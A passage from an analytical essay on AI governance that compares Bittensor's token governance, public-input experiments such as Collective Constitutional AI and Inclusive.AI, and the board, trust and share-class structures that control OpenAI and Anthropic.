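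| ALI: proposals | On paper | No | Probably | Votes and removals | Which characters are available |

### The case for Bittensor

Bittensor is far more open than a company like OpenAI. Anyone can start a subnet or apply to do its work without showing identification. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, Steeves, known as Const, argues that the network also distributed its tokens fairly, because it sold or gave none to insiders before launch and people have earned them by working on the network for five years. This openness is valuable and would be difficult to add later. It lets people compete for money and stake, but neither gives them a vote on upgrades.

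Some evidence also suggests that stake spreads out as subnets grow. Lui and Sun found that a subnet's HHI had a correlation of −0.67 with its number of wallets and −0.59 with its age. The age correlation compares old subnets with young ones, so it may partly reflect which subnets survived and doesn't establish that stake became less concentrated in any given subnet. The decline in HHI also levels off after six months at about 0.08, which is equivalent to stake split equally among 12 or 13 holders.

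The freedom to leave has had more visible effects. Covenant could take its methods elsewhere, and because its work was open source, other people soon began training a smaller model in one of its old subnets. Within hours of Covenant's departure, Steeves proposed making subnet owners lock up their tokens, which would limit the owners but not the Triumvirate. Gaspar reports that Covenant sold all of its subnet tokens and that their prices fell by as much as 40 percent almost at once, so ordinary holders who sold later got less than Covenant did.

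Steeves's main defense is that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions. In June he acknowledged that he and a small group of trusted engineers still set Bittensor's direction, and argued that giving up control too early would lock in a mediocre system. He compared this arrangement with Bitcoin, whose anonymous creator ran it for about two and a half years before disappearing.

DAOs keep admin keys for a similar reason, and Bittensor has had flaws that needed quick repairs. But the people who make emergency repairs don't also need to decide how the network distributes money or which new subnets receive any. The Bitcoin comparison is also getting weaker, because Bittensor's founders have controlled it for about twice as long as Bitcoin's founder controlled Bitcoin. In June Steeves estimated that giving up the keys would take about another 18 months, until around the end of 2027.

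## What public-input processes change in a model

Public-input processes address a model's behavior directly, which token votes seldom do. A developer asks a sample of people how its model should answer, and may use their views in the rules or data that train it. The developer, or someone it picks, usually frames the questions, chooses whom to ask, combines the answers, turns them into something engineers can use, and decides whether to release the resulting model.

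Suppose the chatbot company consults the public about political messages instead of holding a vote. It could report every answer honestly and still get the result it wanted by choosing how to word the questions, whom to ask, and how to interpret the answers. "Should campaigns be able to reach voters more cheaply?" will probably get more favorable answers than "Should the chatbot use what it knows about you to change your vote?" Campaign staff will answer differently from the people who would receive the messages, many of whom may not use the chatbot at all. If 60 percent of the sample wants a ban, the company can call that a mandate or a sign of deep disagreement.

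### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, trained a model using public input. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI. In this method, the model compares pairs of answers against a list of written principles, its constitution, and training makes the answers that fit the principles more likely. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public.

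A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, though its tools couldn't match it by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used an online platform called Polis to agree or disagree with short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

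The researchers had more influence over the agenda than these numbers suggest. They wrote 21 opening statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. They also cut the public's statements to 275. Most of the categories they removed are hard to object to, such as duplicates, nonsense and abuse. But they also dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way of reporting anything. That was a sensible technical judgment, but it was also a decision about which tools the model would have, and nobody had asked the participants about that.

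To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. A statement's score is the product of its support in each group:

*GAC*(*s*) = Π*_g_* *P*(agree | *g*, *s*),

where *P*(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* agrees with statement *s*. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each. The larger group had 708 people and the smaller one 386 (slightly more in total than the reported sample). If everyone in the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one backed a statement, about 89 percent of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.70 and fail.

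The smaller group could block statements that most people wanted, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, is too harsh in describing the process as a kind of majority rule. But the formula protects only the minorities that Polis identifies as groups. Suppose blind people are 2 percent of each group and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would still score 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, as high as any statement in the experiment.

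The researchers took the public's best-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded the list as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The result was 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own list, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

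### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half of their concepts. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it shouldn't.

The two models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3 and 72.4 percent on a test of language understanding and 85.6 and 85.2 percent on grade-school math. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with one of the larger improvements in disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public's model matched the views of every American political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage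 points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

Human raters found no significant difference between the models in helpfulness, but they did find a small one in harmlessness. Huang and colleagues label the harmlessness score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model was rated less harmful.

Since nothing else differed between the two models, the public's list almost certainly caused the drop in bias. It is much less certain that the model followed the list. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Being as objective as possible will sometimes conflict with being as friendly as possible, and the participants never said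 which they preferred.

This was a research model, but Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic also used one of the public's clauses, on respect for disability rights, to train a model it deployed. The clause entered the constitution with Claude 3. Anthropic's list already covered about half of the public's ideas, so the company and the public agreed more than one clause out of 75 principles suggests. Anthropic alone decided what to do with the other half.

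### What OpenAI did with its rankings

In its August 2025 exercise, OpenAI asked participants about examples instead of rules. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts, mostly on subjects where people could reasonably disagree. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

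The 80 percent agreement between participants and the model that ranked answers by the Model Spec is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, choosing at random would produce 50 percent agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the ranking model, so the model may have agreed with participants for reasons that had little to do with the Spec.

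The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. But reading every response by hand will not work for much larger groups.

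OpenAI sorted the proposals into those that clarified its existing principles and those that changed them. Its internal reviewers then weighed them against safety policy, technical limits and product changes already under way. They held back proposals in two main areas, citing practical challenges. OpenAI worried that permissive rules could allow mass manipulation. It pointed out that people judging single answers had not necessarily considered the effects of using the model for targeted political persuasion at scale, and had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence.

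This looks like the reverse of the political-messages case. The company seems to have been stricter than the public, and the advantage of advisory input was that the company could keep a safeguard that a binding vote might have removed. But the company could also use the same review to reject a proposal because it clashed with a product launch, and outsiders could not tell which reason had decided the matter.

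### A vote with DAO tools

In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues tested whether the voting rules make a difference. Their 183 participants were people with visual impairments and people from the Global South, including Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The participants looked at a picture of a nurse helping a CEO, generated by OpenAI's DALL-E, and discussed it with a chatbot and with each other. Then they voted on what the model should do when a prompt doesn't specify what people look like. The options were to carry on as before, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or have users add tags to their prompts.

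Participants voted on Snapshot, the platform that off-chain DAOs use. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 44 to 47 people. Two groups used ranked voting and two used quadratic voting. In one group of each pair, every member had the same number of tokens. In the other, 20 percent of the members had 80 percent of the tokens.

Under quadratic voting, casting *v* votes for an option takes *v*² tokens. In the unequal groups, a favored member had on average 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. If every member put all their tokens on one option, someone with 16 times the tokens would get only four times as many votes. The favored fifth would then have half of the votes, compared with 80 percent if each token counted as one vote. But quadratic voting only reduces their share this way if nobody can vote under several names. Someone who spread 16 tokens over 16 accounts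 would get 16 votes instead of four, and opening another wallet is easy in most DAOs.

Among the 102 people in the first round, the voting method affected how they divided their tokens (*p* = 0.02). The option of using additional information about the user received a share about 11 percentage points lower under quadratic voting. Whether tokens were distributed equally made no significant difference. Sharma and colleagues conclude that different rules produced different winners. But by average share of tokens, tracking users' preferences came first under all four sets of rules in this round, with 30 to 34 percent. They also report that the distribution of tokens mattered among blind participants, though that result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.08).

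Participants rated quadratic voting 0.39 points fairer on a five-point scale, and felt it gave them more of a voice when everyone had equal tokens. However, the analysis included 23 ratings, so a few such differences would turn up by chance. A later paper on the same system, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), does report that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants significantly more influence than one vote per person.

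Participants gave an average rating of 6.14 out of 7 when asked whether their contributions would help shape the final model. But the experiment tested voting rules, not a retrained model, and the vote did not bind OpenAI. One participant suspected that developers might find it "too much work to meet the needs of disabled people". A well-run vote can make people feel they have power over a model when they have none, which is a good reason not to judge these processes by participants' satisfaction.

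### Communities that write their own rules

Collective Constitutional AI needed a company willing to train a model. CIP's *Community Models* describes a way to avoid this requirement. A group writes a constitution on Polis, using the same scoring formula. Each time somebody asks a question, software checks the question against the constitution, drafts an answer, then evaluates and revises the draft before showing the user anything.

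The weights don't change, so this works more like a system prompt than training and can probably be defeated in similar ways. A community that ran an open model on its own server could still keep its rules in place without any developer's cooperation.

CIP tried this with several communities and describes three. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain AI policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Nigerian influencers wanted warnings about ethical red lines and respect for the country's many cultures and religions. The Second Life Project, a group of people returning to society after long prison terms, told the model always to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. Its members also knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them, which a panel of outside experts would probably have missed.

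All three groups finished their constitutions and got working models, which they then mostly didn't use. CIP's explanation is that people use chatbots alone, and anyone who wants a different answer can ask for one. It now thinks collective rules are most useful where individuals can't choose the system, such as a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage software or a court's legal tools. The explanation is convincing, though three communities are limited evidence for it. If it's right, personal chatbots may have been the least promising subject for the original experiments, because that is where people least need a vote.

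### Public input up to late 2026

Most leading developers had tried public input by 2024. Ovadya and colleagues list Google DeepMind's STELA project, Meta's Community Forums and OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grant program. Meta intended its forums to represent the public, but they only informed its policies and product decisions.

In February 2025 OpenAI said it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behavior. Such a review would have been a useful last step for the August exercise, in which participants never saw the final proposals.

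Anthropic had help from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy on the new constitution it published in 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Experts may well write better rules than a thousand people voting on proposals, but they don't represent the public. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline production models, so even a rule the public had written might not apply to a model the company used internally.

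For its Public Record survey series, Anthropic (2026) questioned nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, about 50 times as many as in the 2023 experiment. But Anthropic asked about their hopes and fears for AI, not what Claude should do. Curing diseases was among the top three hopes for 48 percent of respondents. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, at 64 percent overall. A constitution can do little about job losses, because they depend on what companies build and whom they sell it to.

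Each developer that ran one of these exercises could have ignored the results without breaking a rule, and the public would have had no procedure for overruling the developer.

### How much power changed hands

Ovadya and colleagues define Democracy Levels from 0 (the company decides alone) to 5 (the public process can redesign itself), and use rules on AI persuasion as an example. A level 1 process would only recommend such rules, while a level 2 process would have to write them in a form ready to take effect. At level 4, a binding process could start automatically before the company deploys a new model.

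They place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's statements. It could have reached level 3 if Anthropic had made a binding promise to adopt the result, even one limited to, for instance, two years.

Their scale builds on several older ones, including the ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, when American cities were consulting poor residents about redevelopment. Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She didn't count the bottom two as participation, and called the next three tokenism because officials could listen to citizens and still do what they wanted. Citizens have real power only from partnership upward, where officials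 must at least negotiate with them.

| Experiment | Who framed the questions | Democracy level | Arnstein's rung | Effect on a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and CIP | 1 | Consultation | One clause in a deployed model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI | 1 | Consultation | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Inclusive.AI | University researchers | 0 | Consultation at most | No direct effect |

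Inclusive.AI gets a 0 because OpenAI kept the whole decision about DALL-E, even though the vote was the most formal of the three. Community Models is harder to score because a group that runs its own model has something close to citizen control over the rules, but only for a chatbot that few people use.

The two scales identify different failures. Arnstein's lowest rungs are for exercises meant to win people over or calm them down. The Democracy Levels have no separate place for these, so a company that consulted the public purely for publicity would be at level 0 or 1, along with sincere companies. But the Democracy Levels come with a checklist for judging whether a process is good enough to deserve more power. Its criteria include whether participants were representative and informed, whether they deliberated, and whether the process could withstand manipulation.

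By that standard, Collective Constitutional AI was not ready for level 3. Participants voted on one another's statements but didn't discuss them, and they saw no examples of how a principle would change the model's answers. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels with a weak process risks binding everyone to a bad decision.

### Behavior without ownership

Critics object mainly to what these processes leave out. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could say how polite the chatbot should be, but not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one, who should own it or which customers should get it. Huang and colleagues concede that their method doesn't cover organizational and governance decisions and could do harm by distracting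 people from them.

Those decisions were being made elsewhere. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House, which called it "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a lab-funded body to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. Austin complains that no government agency would oversee this body, and that the administration chose what to allow without a public vote or an open process. An article from Publix, a Berlin center for journalism, urges civil society to ask who funds AI research, who owns the data and who decides what counts as progress.

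*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of the labs and national governments, that could slow the development of dangerous AI. Companies would no longer frame the questions, and deployment would be on the agenda. The proposal would not by itself give the assembly control over anyone's model weights or servers.

### The case for advice

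The best argument for these processes is that they avoid most of the problems of DAOs. Nobody can buy a seat in a random sample, and a would-be briber has to find the participants before they finish. Apathy also matters less, because a truly random sample of 1,000 people estimates the public's view to within about 3 percentage points, while the hundreds of thousands who took part in Facebook's last vote represented only themselves. The samples in these experiments came partly from people willing to take surveys, so they were not truly random, but they were far more representative of the population than a token's largest holders are. The weakness is that the organizer chooses the sample and could deliberately choose an unrepresentative one.

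Advice can also spread quickly and with little effort. Once Anthropic had accepted the disability clause, the clause could apply to every conversation with the model without anyone else needing control over the model. Companies will also agree to a consultation much more readily than to giving others a veto. Ovadya and colleagues argue that organizations and the public need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire.

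That is reasonable as long as the practice produces results. Companies are most likely to accept advice when doing so requires little of them. A developer adopting a rule it had opposed would show that advice has some force, but none of these experiments provides a clear case of this.

Defenders also worry about the effects of binding votes. OpenAI, for example, is concerned about mass persuasion, although a level 2 process could handle this by letting the company veto dangerous rules for reasons it had listed in advance. Protecting minorities is harder. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against "homogenizing democracy", which looks for the majority's true values and then pushes everyone else to go along. A majority could vote to make a model refuse questions about a minority religion, and higher turnout would only make the result look more legitimate.

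Letting people choose among several models or sets of rules would solve much of this. OpenAI mentions multiple defaults as a later possibility, and Community Models already lets each group write its own rules. But separate rules work only when they affect only the people who chose them. A campaign could pick a chatbot that writes targeted political messages, and the voters who received those messages would have had no say in which chatbot was used.

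Ovadya and colleagues accept that individuals should make most decisions about how they use AI. They see a stronger case for collective decisions when third parties are affected, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The political-messages ban meets the first two conditions and probably the third. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's users shouldn't decide on the ban alone, because most of the people affected are voters who may never have used the chatbot.

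### Should anyone democratize AI?

The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing forms of governance, and uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own. He also argues that it is morally shortsighted and creates new oversights, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate its supporters.

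The objection that public input takes too much of people's time is weaker against samples than against mass participation. The 2023 experiment asked a thousand people for about 38 clicks each and required nothing from anyone else. Public input also duplicates government regulation to some degree, since governments can regulate AI companies, but Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments are slower, know less about the technology, stop at national borders and may be undemocratic themselves.

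The experiments give some support to the charge of moral shortsightedness. OpenAI's participants judged answers one at a time and could easily miss how those answers would affect society. In Inclusive.AI, several people defended the picture of a female nurse because most nurses are women, which is true but doesn't settle whether an image generator should keep repeating that pattern. More time and discussion might have changed their minds, or might have shown that they had thought it through and disagreed with the researchers.

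Himmelreich's last objection brings him close to the critics of ownership. If the injustice is that a few companies control a powerful technology, asking the public to help decide how a chatbot behaves does not fix that injustice. The critics conclude that the public should get more power, while Himmelreich concludes that participation is the wrong way to address it.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend democratizing AI against eight common skeptical arguments, which they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Himmelreich objects to direct and broad participation, so he could consistently oppose a vote by every chatbot user and still welcome a more accountable regulator.

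That is roughly what he recommends. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of inviting more people into each decision. The order that took Fable 5 offline had the force that every public-input process has lacked. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and defend them before a legislature would have made the order more democratic, even if no citizens voted on what the model should say.

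## What boards and trusts can enforce

Unlike survey participants, a company's board of directors can fire the chief executive. It can also stop a product or refuse to sell the company. A few AI companies have given a nonprofit or a trust some of the power over the board that investors normally have.

### The legal tools

Suppose the chatbot company's users set up a trust to act for them. The trust could hold a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors but gives it no claim on profits. It could also have the power to veto particular decisions, such as selling the company or releasing a model. The company could also become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter (its founding legal document) states a public purpose. Its directors would then have to balance that purpose with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company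 affects.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the rules are roughly these:

| Tool | Who can change it | Who can sue over it |
|---|---|---|
| Special shares that elect directors | Board and stockholders, usually with the consent of that class | Holder of the shares |
| Public purpose in the charter | Board and a majority of stockholder votes, unless the charter requires more | Stockholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
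| Veto in a contract | Parties to the contract | Holder of the veto |
| Mission of a nonprofit owner | The nonprofit's board, under state supervision | Mainly the state attorney general |

The people a public purpose is meant to help cannot enforce it. A chatbot user, for example, could not sue the company for neglecting humanity. A stockholder could, but the "balance" standard is so loose that directors can defend almost any decision.

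Electing directors is more powerful, but the trust could not give its directors orders. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. If they declined to ban political messages, the trust could only replace them and hope the new directors would instruct the chief executive, who would instruct the engineers.

A company can also promise to obey an outside body. Meta made this promise for its Oversight Board but worded it cautiously. In a 2023 amendment to the trust agreement, Meta commits that its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts (Oversight Board, 2023).

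### Four days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal authority as a board can have. It controlled the business that ran ChatGPT, and investors in that business could not vote on who sat on the board. On November 17, the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

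The board could not run OpenAI without staff, money and computers, and its opponents could take away all three. Nobody had outvoted the board or beaten it in court, and a law firm's review later concluded that it had acted within its discretion.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The investors couldn't replace the directors, but they could withdraw from that deal and refuse to fund the company later.

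Microsoft's position was stronger still. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, had reportedly committed about $13 billion, and had a license to use OpenAI's technology. Within three days it had offered Altman a new research group and promised jobs to employees who followed him. Engineers normally depend on whoever owns the computers and model weights, as the chef depends on the yacht's owner in Hart and Moore's example, but Microsoft was offering these engineers the means to continue their work outside OpenAI.

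The board could still have refused to back down. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But if nearly all the employees had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work at a company not controlled by a nonprofit.

The directors' legal position did win them some concessions. They negotiated over their successors before all but one of them, Adam D'Angelo, left. Altman did not regain a board seat until March 2024, after the review. The directors had barely explained the dismissal in public, which made it hard for anyone to side with them. A board with a better case and a replacement chief executive whom the staff respected might have won.

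### What OpenAI's foundation kept

OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, both examined the plan. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that the investigation into the original plan and a revised one had taken a year and a half. The version OpenAI completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. The foundation owns about 26 percent of the corporation and Microsoft 27 percent, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

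The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and not from its 26 percent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out what these shares do. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs its written approval to:

- change the stated mission
- sell the company or its material assets
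- create other shares that vote on directors
- change the charter in ways that single out the foundation's shares for harm

None of these rights directly affects what a model writes. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee comes closer, because it can require safeguards before a release or halt it, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called these two provisions "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

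The committee's power is therefore a little more than a veto. It could make a filter against targeted political messages a condition of releasing the next model, but only if it judged those messages to be a safety problem rather than an ordinary product question.

The committee is also less independent than it looks. Under the conditions in the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), its chair and at least one other foundation director must stay off the company's board. The other directors can sit on both boards, so a majority of the foundation's directors could be supervising decisions they made themselves. The company's compliance officer helps train them to keep the two roles separate.

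Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was an attempt to do so, but it failed and therefore does little to support OpenAI's case.

### Who can hold OpenAI to the terms

The California memorandum is a contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general, and neither can end it alone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its own rights. That leaves time to object, but the attorney general would still need a court to stop the change. A user who thought OpenAI was breaking the terms could only write to the attorney general to ask for action.

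The attorney general at least has ways to get information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major transactions.

Elon Musk, a cofounder who had given OpenAI $38 million, tried to enforce its original mission in court by suing in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on their form.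 Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The plaintiff was one of the few who could easily afford 21 months of litigation and a full trial, and there was still no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it has a trust rather than a foundation. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust's power to elect board members grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

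Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for that sale, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | General vote | What else it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | 49.9% | Carries a claim on profits |
| F | A company owned by the seven cofounders | 50.1% | Nothing |
| T | The trust | None | Elects and removes most directors |
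| E | Employees other than the cofounders | None | Votes on a few specified matters |
| N | Suppliers and other business partners | None | Carries a claim on profits |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Class N shares, but OpenAI's control the company and Anthropic's have no vote. Of Anthropic's shares, only Class A was for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If one buyer acquired every Class A share, the founders could still win a general vote by 50.1 to 49.9. That vote fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if no majority of the founders agrees, their votes generally follow the pattern of the Class A votes.

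Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. A majority of them appoints each new trustee, after notifying a committee of the company's board, for a one-year term that they can renew indefinitely (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). In October they added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). No user, citizen or public official votes on who becomes a trustee. Choosing their own successors protects the trustees from investors, but it also leaves the public they are supposed to serve unable to remove them.

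The trust used its main power in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Anthropic's president welcomed the choice, so the appointment is weak evidence of what would happen if the trust and the company disagreed.

The trust also left some of its power unused. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, the trust's directors could not outvote management's side of the board, although the trust could have filled the seat at any time. Zinner adds that one of the four seats now needs another approval,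 so the trust may not be able to fill all four by itself.

The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, but they get advance notice of certain acts, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This is one of the few provisions at either company that deals with custody of the weights, and it would give the trust's directors a chance to object before the weights were transferred.

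### How stockholders can change the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by advisers who helped design the trust, describes who could amend and enforce it. A large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The company could enforce the trust agreement in court, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough.

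*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check because the trust agreement was secret. In the company's charter, loops found no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. Any override would therefore have to be in the secret agreement. As late as October 22, 2026, a Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

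Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, among the exhibits to its filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

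If he is right, the people who could overrule Anthropic's trust are much like the people who defeated OpenAI's board. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit, while Anthropic's would have a legal procedure. The procedure is more orderly, and it may only formalize a result the staff could force anyway. It also weakens the trust when the public would need it most, which is when everyone at the company wants to go ahead. Employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so anyone who leaves for a rival in protest also gives up their vote.

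The suppliers have no general vote, but Microsoft had influence over OpenAI in 2023 without one. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, and both sell it computing power. Google can tie some of its financing to revenue targets. If the trust's directors delayed a profitable model for safety, Anthropic might miss a target and lose that financing. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used their contracts to apply pressure, and the share sale left Anthropic with about $117 billion, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

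### Workers, users and governments as owners

Other proposals would change who the owners are. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* lists several for AI companies.

**Employee voting stock.** Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. Voting stock would give employees more practical control than any other group discussed here, because they already edit the prompts, run the training and guard the weights. But they are few, well paid and often own a lot of company stock. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees can't necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest when so much of their money is at stake.

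**A public council with a board seat** could consist of experts and ordinary citizens who rotate on and off. With one seat out of seven, it would hold none of the control points, but its director would see internal plans that are never made public. The council's decisions on a question such as political messages would be binding only under a separate contract.

A golden share is a single share that lets its holder veto specified actions. An outside organization could use one to stop a sale, a transfer of model weights or a dangerous release, but not to make the company train a better model.

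A **purpose trust** would hold a company's voting stock on behalf of a mission and could appoint every director. Patagonia's purpose trust holds all of the clothing company's voting stock, which is about 2 percent of its shares, and a nonprofit owns the rest. A purpose trust could use every control point the company holds, but only through the board. The company also has to set up the trust before investors gain rights that the company would need to buy back.

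A cooperative would let users or workers elect the board and share the profits. News agencies have long worked this way. The Associated Press began as a cooperative of newspapers in the 19th century. Cooperative ownership isn't always permanent, though. Visa was a cooperative of banks before it became an investor-owned company.

Money is the larger difficulty. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026, mostly for computing, came to about $70.7 billion. A cooperative with ten million members would need about $7,000 from each to cover that, before counting any revenue. Users could much more easily own a company that adapts published weights. They would then control the fine-tuning, prompts, filters and updates, though probably not the computers.

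Governments could buy shares, but a small stake gives them little say. In 2025 the US government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with its board on most matters. That same year it obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets the president block plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad. The golden share gave the government more control than the Intel stake did, but no claim on profits. At Anthropic, a government that bought a fifth of the Class A shares would have about 10 percent of the general vote and could not elect any director if the founders objected.

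### Are legal rights empty without the keys?

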